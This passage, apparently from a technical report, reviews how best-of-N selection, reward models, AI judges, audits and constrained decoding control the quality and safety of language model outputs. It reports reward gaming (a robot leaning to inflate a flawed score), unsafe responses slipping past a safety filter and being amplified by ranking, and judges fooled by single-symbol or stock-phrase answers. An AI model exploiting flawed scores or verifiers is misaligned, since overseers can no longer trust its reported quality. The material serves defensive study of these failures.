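Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned. A reinforcement learning system trained on that score leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers built from human demonstrations beat the fully optimized system on all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 1% also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those was a pinball game, the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied. The guarantee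 covers an ideal quantilizer, but the experiments used neural networks that only approximated one.

### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

Researchers often measure how far selection moves a system from its generator with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each output the system releases, they take the ratio between the system's probability of releasing it and the generator's probability of producing it. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of these ratios. Many papers state that for best-of-N it equals

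log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 5.9 for N = 1,000, using natural logarithms.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their example, a generator has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As N grows, best-of-N picks the better output almost every time, which makes that output at most twice as likely as before. The true divergence therefore never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the generator has so many possible outputs that it rarely produces the same one twice in N draws.

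Even the exact KL divergence can be small when a rare harm becomes much more common. If a harm's probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, and the probabilities of all other outputs shrink proportionally, the divergence is only about 0.006. The natural logarithm of the 1,000-fold increase is 6.9, and the divergence weights it by the 0.1% of outputs that are harmful.

The table shows how common a one-in-a-million harm could become under three limits. Best-of-1,000 satisfies all three, but the second and third also allow systems that make the harm much more common than best-of-1,000 can.

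| What is known about the system | Highest possible rate of the harm |
|---|---|
| No output is more than 1,000 times as likely as before | 0.1% |
| Released outputs are, on average, at most 1,000 times as likely as before | 3.2% |
| The KL divergence is at most 5.9 | 48% |

A developer who reports a KL divergence of 5.9 and nothing else therefore hasn't ruled out that the system causes the harm on almost half of requests.

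### Why more candidates can make the answer worse

Rare outputs also affect ordinary quality, because a learned score can be badly wrong about them. Suppose one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets the highest possible score, 1, and all other outputs are scored exactly right. The score's root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but best-of-N with 10,000 candidates picks a worthless output 63% of the time.

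Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* using two quantities. The reward-model error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between the score and the true quality over the generator's usual outputs. The coverage coefficient, C, describes how readily the generator produces good outputs, with a higher C meaning worse coverage. If the generator is right 5% of the time, an ideal system that gives only right answers makes each right answer 20 times as likely, so C is 20.

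They first prove that no selection method can guarantee a quality shortfall smaller than ¼ × √C × ε compared with a system of coverage C. With C = 20, ε = 0.05 and quality measured from 0 to 1, this limit is about 0.06. More computation can't lower the limit, because the score doesn't contain enough information.

For best-of-N, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √N × ε,

ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. The term C/N falls as N grows, because a larger batch is more likely to include a good answer. The term √N × ε rises, for the same reason that rare harms can multiply. Selection makes each output at most N times as likely, so it can raise the mean squared error of the scores by a factor of up to N. With ε = 0.05, this term is 0.5 at N = 100 and reaches 1, the whole quality scale, at N = 400.

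The best N is therefore on the order of (C/ε)^(2/3), or about 50 in this example. Huang and colleagues also construct problems on which best-of-N gets worse at this rate, so the rising term isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best N varies by prompt, and developers usually can't know it in advance.

### A sampler that stops multiplying

Huang and colleagues propose a method that separates the amount of computation from the strength of selection. It works as follows:

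1. The system draws N candidates and scores them.
2. It gives each candidate the weight (score − λ)/β, or zero if that is negative. The designers choose β, and the system sets λ so that the weights average 1.
3. It draws candidates again, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and releases the first one it accepts. If it accepts none of N, it releases one further draw.

Suppose a generator produces four outputs equally often, with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and β is 0.2. Then λ is 1/3, and the weights are 0, 0.33, 1.33 and 2.33. The system releases the top-scoring output 58% of the time, however many candidates it draws, while best-of-N would release it almost every time. If the generator also had a one-in-a-million output with a perfect score of 1, the system would release it only about 3.3 times as often as the generator produces it.

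The method is pessimistic in that it discounts high scores on rare outputs. The largest multiplier is roughly the score range divided by β, and more draws only make the system follow the intended weights more closely. With the right β, the shortfall is at most a constant times √C × ε, and no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. Choosing that β requires at least rough estimates of C and ε. Quality can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

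A similar sampler that penalises KL divergence doesn't have this guarantee for any β. Its weights grow exponentially with the score, so the multiplier can be of the order of e^(1/β) when scores run from 0 to 1. For β = 0.05, that is nearly 500 million, compared with about 20 for the pessimistic method.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods by generating about 20,000 answers per question and resampling from them. The table shows how much each method changed the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, relative to a single draw. The questions came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and each method could use up to 8,192 draws.

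| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-N | Pessimistic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic sampler clearly helped with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two largest. Many of the differences across the paper's tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also somewhat favours the pessimistic sampler, which used the best β for each case while best-of-N used a fixed, very large N. Huang and colleagues suspect that best-of-N did well because these tasks have only right and wrong answers, and their theory predicts that best-of-N is close to optimal for such tasks. They expect a larger gap between the methods when graders also judge the reasoning.

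### Accuracy at the very top of the score range

Accuracy also has a limit when we choose the top-scoring of N answers. Iyengar proves that, as N grows, accuracy converges to the precision at the very top of the score range, not the average precision over everything the verifier accepts. If 90% of answers scoring above 0.9 are right but only 40% of those with the maximum score are, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches 40%.

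Whether picking the top-scoring answer helps or hurts depends on the data. Iyengar examined a score that combines the verdicts of many AI judges and reward models. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for selecting among answers that a judge had accepted. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, worse than using a single judge call (46–49%).

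Two papers from 2026 examine what happens near the top. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, and right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more. Best-of-N then improves at first and later gets worse, eventually approaching 0% accuracy. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

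N = exp(d² / 2v²),

where d is the difference between the average scores and v is the difference between the standard deviations. If d = 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.3, this is about 260 candidates. If they are 1 and 1.5, it is about 7. A trial with two or three candidates per question shows only whether right answers usually beat wrong ones, so it can't reveal which kind will win at large N.

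Yano and colleagues suggest estimating the turning point without labels by fitting two bell curves to a batch of scores and assuming that the curve with the higher average score represents the right answers. That assumption fails when wrong answers score higher on average, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### A safety filter followed by a score

Many systems filter out candidates that look unsafe, then release the highest-scoring one left. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how choosing by score can make the filter's mistakes more common among released outputs. In their simulation, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the rest. The unsafe candidates that pass have lower true quality than the safe ones, but their scores vary much more. The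 share of released outputs that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Picking at random among the candidates that pass keeps the share near its starting level.

The effect was much smaller with real language models. Wachi and colleagues took harmful requests from three public benchmarks and drew 256 responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and ranked those that passed with a reward model called Beaver. A different classifier judged 9.1% of the released responses unsafe with one candidate and 13.4% with 256. When they replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, but kept the same responses and filter, the share fell to 6.8%.

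The difference came almost entirely from cases where both safe and unsafe responses had passed the filter. With 256 candidates, an unsafe response outscored every safe one on 11.7% of requests with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted from the filter's error rate alone whether drawing more candidates would make the system safer or less safe.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a version of the pessimistic sampler that works on the responses that pass the filter. With Beaver, it kept the unsafe share closer to its starting level. But with Skywork, it released unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than best-of-N, because it made less use of Skywork's ranking, which tended to place safe responses higher.

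## Can weak verifiers be combined, and how are their error rates measured?

Most tasks have no sound verifier, so designers have to rely on fallible ones such as AI judges, reward models and unit tests. Combining several helps if they make different mistakes, and designers can measure how many mistakes remain.

### Measured error rates

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of the automatic verifiers that developers use to train and evaluate language models. The table shows some of the error rates it collected.

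| Verifier | Tested on | Bad candidates accepted | Good candidates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| AI judge | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Reward model (AceMath-7B-RM) | Calibration sets | 2.0% | 39.2% |
| Unit tests | MBPP | 15.3% | Not given |

A rule-based checker compares the final answer with an answer key. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of such checkers accepted from 53.8% to 95.2% of answers that were mathematically equivalent to the key.

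AI judges mostly accept too many wrong answers, although the AceMath reward model shows that learned verifiers can also reject too many right ones. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a paper on training with unreliable verifiers, estimated a single pair of error rates for AceMath from a small set with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the wrong answers were artificial corruptions of right ones. A generator's own mistakes may be harder to spot, so the 2% rate of accepting wrong answers is probably too low. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) found that most of the reward models tested on hard problems barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

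The reference standard can also be wrong. The MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that the more thorough reference tests rejected, but on inspection only about half of that 15.3% were faulty.

All these rates are for ordinary mistakes. When researchers submitted responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%.

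The error rates of AI judges, like those of unit tests, depend on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, but 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models' wrong answers often contradict themselves, whereas strong models tend to make one early mistake and reason consistently from it, so the judge has fewer contradictions to notice.

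The judge adds little when it accepts 83% of the stronger generator's wrong answers. Suppose it also accepts every right answer. If the weaker generator is right 50% of the time, 76% of the answers the judge accepts from it are right. If the stronger generator is right 90% of the time, that share is only 92%, so almost all the assurance comes from the generator. A better judge didn't solve this problem. On answers from strong generators, GPT-4o improved accuracy by at most 10 percentage points, about as much as the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

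### When voting helps

Suppose several judges each accept 10% of bad candidates and reject 10% of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of three judges accepts 2.8% of bad candidates, and a majority vote of nine accepts 0.09%. The majority rejects good candidates at the same rates.

Real judges share many of their mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

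effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. The expected accuracy was about 94% in a simulation of independent judges that had the same individual error rates and allowed for some items being harder than others. The best single judge scored 71.8%, so adding the other eight raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

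Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much, since the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Many of the items were ambiguous, so some "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was only as informative as 2.7 independent votes. On a different task, choosing the better of two responses, the figure was 2.0.

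Voting can even lower the precision of acceptance. Let F₁ be the share of bad candidates that one judge call accepts and F_k the share that a majority of k calls accepts, and define T₁ and T_k in the same way for good candidates. Iyengar proves that, with unlimited attempts at a task, voting lowers precision exactly when

F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

meaning that it multiplies false acceptances by more than true ones.

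For example, a verifier might check 100 candidates, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad. Thirty-six of the bad candidates are deceptive and pass a single call 75% of the time, while the other 24 pass 5% of the time. Thirty-six of the good candidates always pass and the other 4 never do. A single call accepts 36 good candidates and, on average, 28.2 bad ones, for a precision of 56%. A majority vote over very many calls accepts the same 36 good candidates, all 36 deceptive ones and none of the other 24 bad ones, so precision falls to 50%.

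Precision can rise even when false acceptances increase. If each of the 40 good candidates instead passed a single call 60% of the time, a majority vote over many calls would accept them all. Precision would then rise from 46% to 53%, with the same increase in false acceptances as before.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Going from one call to a majority vote over nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a larger proportional rise than for right answers (93.1% to 95.5%). Voting lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely moved, and the share of problems solved changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, where the same judges disagreed more about wrong answers, voting cut false acceptances by a quarter and,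 with 64 candidates, raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 points.

### Giving better verifiers more weight

A plain vote counts a poor verifier as much as a good one. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built a system called Weaver that weights verifiers by their estimated accuracy. It combines 33 reward models and AI judges as follows:

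1. It converts each verifier's scores into accept or reject and discards verifiers that look unreliable.
2. It estimates the accuracy of the rest from how often they agree with one another.
3. It calculates the probability that each candidate is right, given all the verdicts, and picks the candidate with the highest probability.

The second step needs very few ground-truth labels. Suppose half of the answers are right, and two verifiers each judge 80% of answers correctly, with independent mistakes. Both are correct on 64% of answers and both are mistaken on 4%, so they agree on 68%. If we know that half the answers are right and assume the verifiers are equally good, we can calculate the 80% from the 68%. Weaver does this for many verifiers, using labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate what share of answers is right.

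This calculation's weakness is that it assumes verifiers make mistakes independently. Two copies of the same verifier always agree, so the calculation would give both an error rate of zero, however often they are wrong.

Weaver nonetheless worked well in the tests reported in its paper. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question on four benchmarks, and Weaver picked a correct one 87.7% of the time on average. Choosing the most common answer scored 72.2%, an unweighted average of ten leading reward models scored 69.1%, and a perfect verifier would have scored 91.9%.

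In contrast, Kohli found that the reliable weighting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between real and independent judges. This may be partly because the judges in that panel were about equally accurate, so weighting them could change little, whereas Weaver's verifiers differed in accuracy by up to 37.5 points. Weaver's task was also easier, since it only required ranking one right answer above the wrong ones in a batch of 100. Its gains shrank as more verifiers were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared biases on hard questions.

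An ensemble that does well on one set of questions may do badly on another. Weaver scored 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. In Iyengar's analysis, Weaver's combined score got about 43%, worse than a single judge call, on 646 GPQA questions answered by an older Llama model. The questions and the generator both differed, so it isn't clear which caused the drop.

### Verifiers that AI agents write

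An AI agent could also write a new verifier for each task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 tasks, such as fixing a bug or handling a bank customer's request. Each agent saw only the instructions and environment that someone solving the task would see. The researchers then ran the verifiers on 4,993 hidden test cases, including unusual but valid solutions and deliberate attacks.

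Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79–96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21–70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of valid ones.

In the detailed records, which covered nine models, verifiers that rejected everything accounted for 88–96% of false rejections. These verifiers also reject every invalid solution, so the averages overstate how well the agents catch bad work.

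In one banking task, the agent wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. The verifier then rejected all nine valid solutions because each used that query. The agent had tried to test its verifier, but its sample solution didn't use the query either, and it never confirmed that any correct solution passed. In other cases, the agents' tests passed only because the sample solutions followed the same unnecessary restrictions as the verifier. Yin and colleagues suggest testing verifiers on solutions that differ in ways the task allows.

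The established benchmarks behind these tasks also had faults, often in the opposite direction. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their 267 original tasks because of faulty verifiers or answer keys. In 35 of those 45 tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

### Auditing what the system releases

The most direct way to find out how often a system releases bad outputs is to draw a random sample of released outputs and have people check them carefully. If a share r of releases is bad, the chance that n sampled outputs are all good is

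(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If an audit of n outputs finds no errors, developers can therefore say with 95% confidence that r is at most about 3/n.

With 3,000 clean audits, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 bad outputs in a million releases. The true number could be zero, but 3,000 audits are too few to establish that. A limit of one in a million would require about three million clean audits. A single error among n audits raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

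The rule assumes that auditors notice every bad output. If they notice only half, 3,000 clean audits are consistent with up to 2,000 bad outputs in a million. The sample also has to be random, so the rule doesn't apply to audits of outputs that users reported or that engineers found interesting.

An audit of released outputs directly measures the share that are bad, without requiring developers to know how good the generator is. But it can't measure what share of good candidates the verifier rejects or what share of bad candidates it accepts. To estimate those rates, developers also have to label a sample of rejected candidates.

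Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that an AI judge no more capable than the model it assesses can at most halve the number of human labels developers need, even after they correct for the judge's biases.

### Setting a pass mark by conformal calibration

If a verifier gives scores, developers can choose the pass mark to achieve a target false-acceptance rate. Conformal calibration does this without assumptions about how the scores are distributed. Suppose developers collect 999 bad candidates, each from a different task, and set the pass mark at the tenth-highest score. A new bad candidate passes only if it scores above that mark, which puts it in the top ten of all 1,000. If the new candidate comes from the same source as the others, every rank is equally likely, so its chance of passing is at most 10 in 1,000, or 1%.

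With n bad examples, the lowest rate developers can guarantee this way is 1/(n + 1). To reach it, they must set the pass mark at the highest score in the set. If that mark is very high, the verifier may also reject most good candidates.

The 1% is an average over tasks and applies to one candidate at a time, so with 20 attempts per request, the risk could be as high as 20%.

Developers can avoid the problem with retries by calibrating the whole loop. They run all 20 attempts on each of 999 tasks, record the highest score that any bad candidate gets on each task, and set the pass mark at the tenth-highest of these 999 scores. On a new task of the same kind, the chance that at least one bad candidate passes within 20 attempts is then at most 1%, even if the verifier's mistakes on a task are correlated.

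*Trust or Escalate*, a 2025 paper by Jung, Brahman and Choi that Kohli discusses, takes a related approach. It uses a judge's confidence to decide when to hand a case to a person, with a guarantee on how often the judge's remaining verdicts match human ones.

### Certified scaling curves

Developers often decide how many candidates (N) to draw by plotting accuracy against N and picking the highest point. Even if each point has a valid 95% confidence interval, the measured accuracy of the point they pick is more likely than the others to be too high by chance. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore calculate a band that covers the whole curve at once with 95% confidence, so it holds for whichever N developers pick. If the band extends ε above and below its centre, developers can choose an N whose true accuracy is within 2ε of the best possible.

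Such bands require many answers. For 100 questions and every N up to 64, a standard method needs 192,000 answers to get within about 3 percentage points. Sarkar and Baichoo reduced this to 79,133 by returning to every question in each round. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variation in their data came from differences between questions, and choosing questions at random adds that variation to the uncertainty. Fewer answers need to be graded than generated, because the auditor only needs to grade an answer when it beats every earlier score for that question. With 64 answers per question, the auditor grades about five on average.

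The audit has to draw enough answers to rule out a rare, still unseen wrong answer with a very high score, which could change the accuracy at large N. It also needs answers to account for random variation. A margin of 3 points is far too wide for severe harms, and narrowing it to 0.1 points would multiply the number of answers needed for this second purpose by about 1,000.

### Why the estimates expire

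An audit, a calibrated pass mark or a certified curve describes only one combination of generator, task mix and retry procedure. A new generator makes different mistakes, and the verifier may miss more of them, as happened when Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen3-32B. A certified curve also applies only to the specific questions used to produce it, although Sarkar and Baichoo give a more demanding version for questions drawn at random from a larger population.

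The mix of tasks matters because error rates vary with difficulty. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhou and colleagues' data, the verifier rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. Suppose 1% of a system's releases are for hard tasks, and an audit of 3,000 releases finds no errors. Only about 30 of the audited releases were for hard tasks, so up to 10% of hard-task releases could be bad. If hard tasks later make up half of all releases, the share of bad releases could reach 5%, even though the generator and the verifier haven't changed.

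Raising the retry limit has a similar effect, because the extra attempts go mostly to hard tasks. The earlier audit did not include any of the outputs these attempts add, because the system had never released them.

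## Can bad candidates be excluded while they are being generated?

When a verifier checks only finished candidates, the generator can write a thousand words of a program that was already invalid after ten. Constrained generation avoids this waste by checking each candidate while it is being written.

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the system draws one. Token masking adds a check:

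1. A checker works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output.
2. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.
3. The system draws a token and repeats the process. It may stop only when the output is complete and valid.

If the checker blocks every invalid step, every finished output is valid, whichever model supplied the probabilities. But some outputs may never finish. A masked model can keep opening brackets without closing them, as Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*. The system then has to stop generating and abstain.

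Masking needs a prefix verifier, which accepts a partial output if and only if some continuation would make it valid. An ordinary compiler can't serve as one, because it rejects an unfinished program even when the rest would make it valid.

### What a prefix verifier saves

Suppose a generator writes 20 random binary digits, and only a string of 20 zeros is valid. If the verifier checks only finished strings, the generator writes about 21 million digits on average before one passes. If the verifier checks each digit as it appears, the generator needs about two tries per digit, so it writes about 40 digits on average. For strings of length D, these averages are 2^D × D and 2D.

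Botta, Li and colleagues (2025) give this example in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* and also prove that some tasks are intractable without a prefix verifier. In their construction, the generator writes D − 1 random binary digits and then a last digit that makes the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence, when the last digit makes it even. The task is to produce a string with an even number of ones. Without a prefix verifier, any method has to search for the secret sequence, which takes on the order of 2^(D − 1) calls to the generator.

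A prefix verifier that applied only the rule about even numbers wouldn't help with this task, since any unfinished string can still be made even. It would also need information about what the generator can write next.

Building the prefix verifier can be as hard as the original task. Botta and colleagues also consider the problem of choosing items from a list so that their weights add up to an exact total. Checking a finished choice takes a few additions, but no fast method is known for deciding whether a partial choice can still reach the total.

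### Which properties masking can enforce

Masking works well for syntax, because a grammar makes it quick to tell whether a partial document or program can still be completed. Masking can also enforce many typing rules and simple policies, such as a list of database tables a query may read. Shields work similarly, blocking unsafe actions by robots and other agents.

Truth is much harder to enforce. To mask every wrong year after "The bridge opened in", the checker would need the correct year. A grammar also can't enforce the overall effect of an output. For example, a grammar that allows a query to delete records also allows it to delete the wrong ones.

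A checker that detects only some violations early gives no guarantee. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) used such a checker for structured documents that had to follow a given schema. The checker raised the share that followed the schema from 68% to 78%.

### How masking changes what the model writes

Suppose a model starts its output with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. Only 1% of continuations after A are valid, while all continuations after B are. Out of 1,000 unconstrained draws, about 9 are valid and start with A, and 100 are valid and start with B. Rejection sampling therefore releases an output starting with A about 8% of the time, and it needs about nine draws per output.

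Masking allows both A and B at the first step because either can lead to a valid output, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time. Later steps then force those outputs into the 1% of continuations that are valid. This changes the relative probabilities of the valid outputs, which rejection sampling preserves.

Park, Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with Mixtral-8x7B in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024). When they asked the model for a binary string ending in 1, it produced one about 90% of the time. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model was about equally likely to start with 0 or 1, and once it had written 0, the only valid output was 00000.

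Masking can also lead a model into a dead end. Lipkin and colleagues give the example of a rule limiting words to five letters. The model can write "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" without breaking the rule, but then it has no sensible way to continue.

### Repairs and their costs

In principle, the system could make the correction exact by multiplying each token's probability, at each step, by the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it wrote freely from there. In the example, A would get 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B would get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so A's share would be the correct 8%. Calculating these chances exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so practical methods estimate them or avoid using them.

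Park and colleagues define grammar-aligned decoding as generation in which every output is valid and valid outputs keep their relative probabilities. Their method starts with masking and records how much probability the mask blocked along each output. Later draws use this record to favour beginnings that are more likely to lead to valid text. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), the method can take thousands of samples to start converging. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method needed about 84 minutes to produce one sample with a full grammar for SQL, a database query language.

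CARS, an adaptive rejection sampling method from Parys and colleagues, lets the model generate freely and discards invalid outputs. At each point in a draft, it also records every invalid token that could have come next and rules those tokens out there in later drafts. Its outputs have the right probabilities from the start. It needed 183 drafts on average to get 100 valid molecules in a chemistry task, compared with 793 for plain rejection sampling. It struggles when violations appear late and the invalid outputs share no opening that it could rule out. In one database-testing task, no exact method got 100 valid outputs from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

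Sequential Monte Carlo steering, which Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced for language models, writes several drafts in parallel. It weights each draft by the share of probability that the mask allowed, then drops low-weight drafts and copies high-weight ones. With ten drafts in the example above, nine would typically start with A and one with B. Once the mask has removed 99% of the probability from each A draft, the nine A drafts have a total weight of 0.09 and the B draft has a weight of 1. A draft picked by weight then starts with A about 8% of the time.

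Lipkin and colleagues sped up this process by drawing a token first and checking only that token. If it is invalid, the system removes it and draws again. On a pattern-matching task, this was about 50 times faster than checking the whole vocabulary. Whether the parallel drafts are worth the extra time depends on how rare valid outputs are. For writing SQL queries, five weighted drafts were right 61% of the time, but drawing ten complete queries and discarding the invalid ones did about as well (60%) in half the time. For stating a planning goal in a formal language, where the unconstrained model was right only 3% of the time, the weighted drafts were right 53% of the time, compared with 21% for drawing ten complete outputs and discarding the invalid ones.

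Parys and colleagues compared several methods on 1,034 questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to turn into SQL. The method in the last row repeatedly revises a valid output.

| Method | Correct queries | Drafts per query |
|---|---|---|
| Token masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Plain rejection sampling | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| Adaptive rejection sampling (CARS) | 57.8% | 1.11 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 56.7% | 10 |
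| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 56.9% | 10 |

The four repairs differ from one another by about as much as results vary between runs, but masking is clearly worse. The relative probabilities the model assigns to valid queries evidently help it find correct ones, and masking distorts those probabilities.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to estimate the correction, using 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. The model only reweights tokens that the mask allows, so every finished output is still valid. On 14 grammars, the KL divergence from the right distribution was on average four to five times lower than with masking, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Developers have to retrain the correction for each new generator, though the mask still guarantees valid outputs.

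### Erasing the last few tokens

A system can also escape a dead end by backtracking, which means erasing the last few tokens and trying again. Botta and colleagues tested this by having CodeLlama-7B write test cases for a function that adds an item to a list. They trained a small verifier on the model's internal activations to predict whether the text so far contained a mistake. When it predicted one, the system erased four tokens and replaced them with the model's most likely choices.

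With backtracking, 71.4% of the requested test cases were correct and distinct. Ordinary sampling at its best settings reached 66.0%, and keeping whichever of two candidates for each line the verifier scored higher reached 68.4%. The gain is uncertain because the 66.0% and 68.4% figures have standard errors of about 4 points. Backtracking reached 66.3% with random verdicts and only 71.9% with a perfect verifier, so the generator was probably the main limit. The method doesn't guarantee validity, since the learned verifier can miss mistakes and the system stops checking after four backtracks.

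### Type-constrained code

Grammars prevent few of the errors that language models make in code. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) found that about 94% of the compilation errors in generated TypeScript programs were type errors, such as passing a number to a function that takes text. They built a prefix verifier that tracks types and searches for ways to turn an unfinished expression into one of the required type. If the model has written the number `num` as the argument to a function that takes text, the verifier blocks the closing bracket but allows `.toString()`, which converts the number to text.

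Across six models, this reduced compilation errors by 74.8% on HumanEval and 56.0% on MBPP. Perfect syntax masking would have reduced them by only 9.0% and 4.8%. The share of programs that passed their tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms, and median generation time rose by 39% on HumanEval and 52% on MBPP.

That experiment, however, applied the constraint only to programs that had failed to compile without it. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) applied the same constraint to every program. On HumanEval, the share of Qwen2.5-32B's programs that passed their tests fell from 82.3% to 72.3%. Even the share that compiled fell, from 98.1% to 90.9%, partly because some programs ran out of time or space.

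The type checker was incomplete, so it rejected some valid TypeScript, such as calls to functions defined later in the program. In one case, the model started to call `isPalindrome` before defining it. The mask blocked the name after the first two letters, so the model wrote `isNaN`, an existing function that tests for something else. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. The type checker would have rejected 982 of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without the mask.

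An incomplete verifier usually only adds extra attempts in rejection sampling, but with masking it can make the model write something worse. Biagiola and colleagues measured this using TOML, a simple format for configuration files. A complete grammar raised Gemma-2-2B's share of exactly correct files from 31% to 48%, but forbidding the optional space before an equals sign lowered it to 29%. For the much larger Qwen3-Coder-Next, forbidding that space cut the share from 62.5% to 1.9%, mostly because generation ran out of time. Forbidding comments made no difference to either model.

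Developers can avoid much of this damage by letting the model write freely first and applying the constraint only if the ordinary compiler rejects the result, as Mündler and colleagues did.

### Valid outputs and unlisted harms

Masking can guarantee validity without any assumptions about the generator, but it can make other harms more common, partly because it removes a natural way to abstain. Suppose a database assistant declines a dangerous request in words 99% of the time and writes a query the other 1%. If the grammar allows only queries, rejection sampling limited to ten draws would release nothing about 90% of the time, while masking would produce a query every time. Designers can prevent this by using a grammar that also allows refusals.

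Masking also breaks the earlier limit on how far selection can multiply a rare harm. Rejection sampling divides the probability of every valid output by the same number, the overall acceptance rate s. With masking, the probability of a valid output x becomes

p(x) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ),

where p(x) is its probability under the generator and Zᵢ is the share of probability that the mask leaves open at step i. This product can be far smaller than s.

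In the example with A and B, suppose only one in a million continuations after A is valid, and every valid one is harmful. Rejection sampling would nearly always end up with B, so it would release a harmful output for about nine requests in a million, while masking would release one for 90% of requests.

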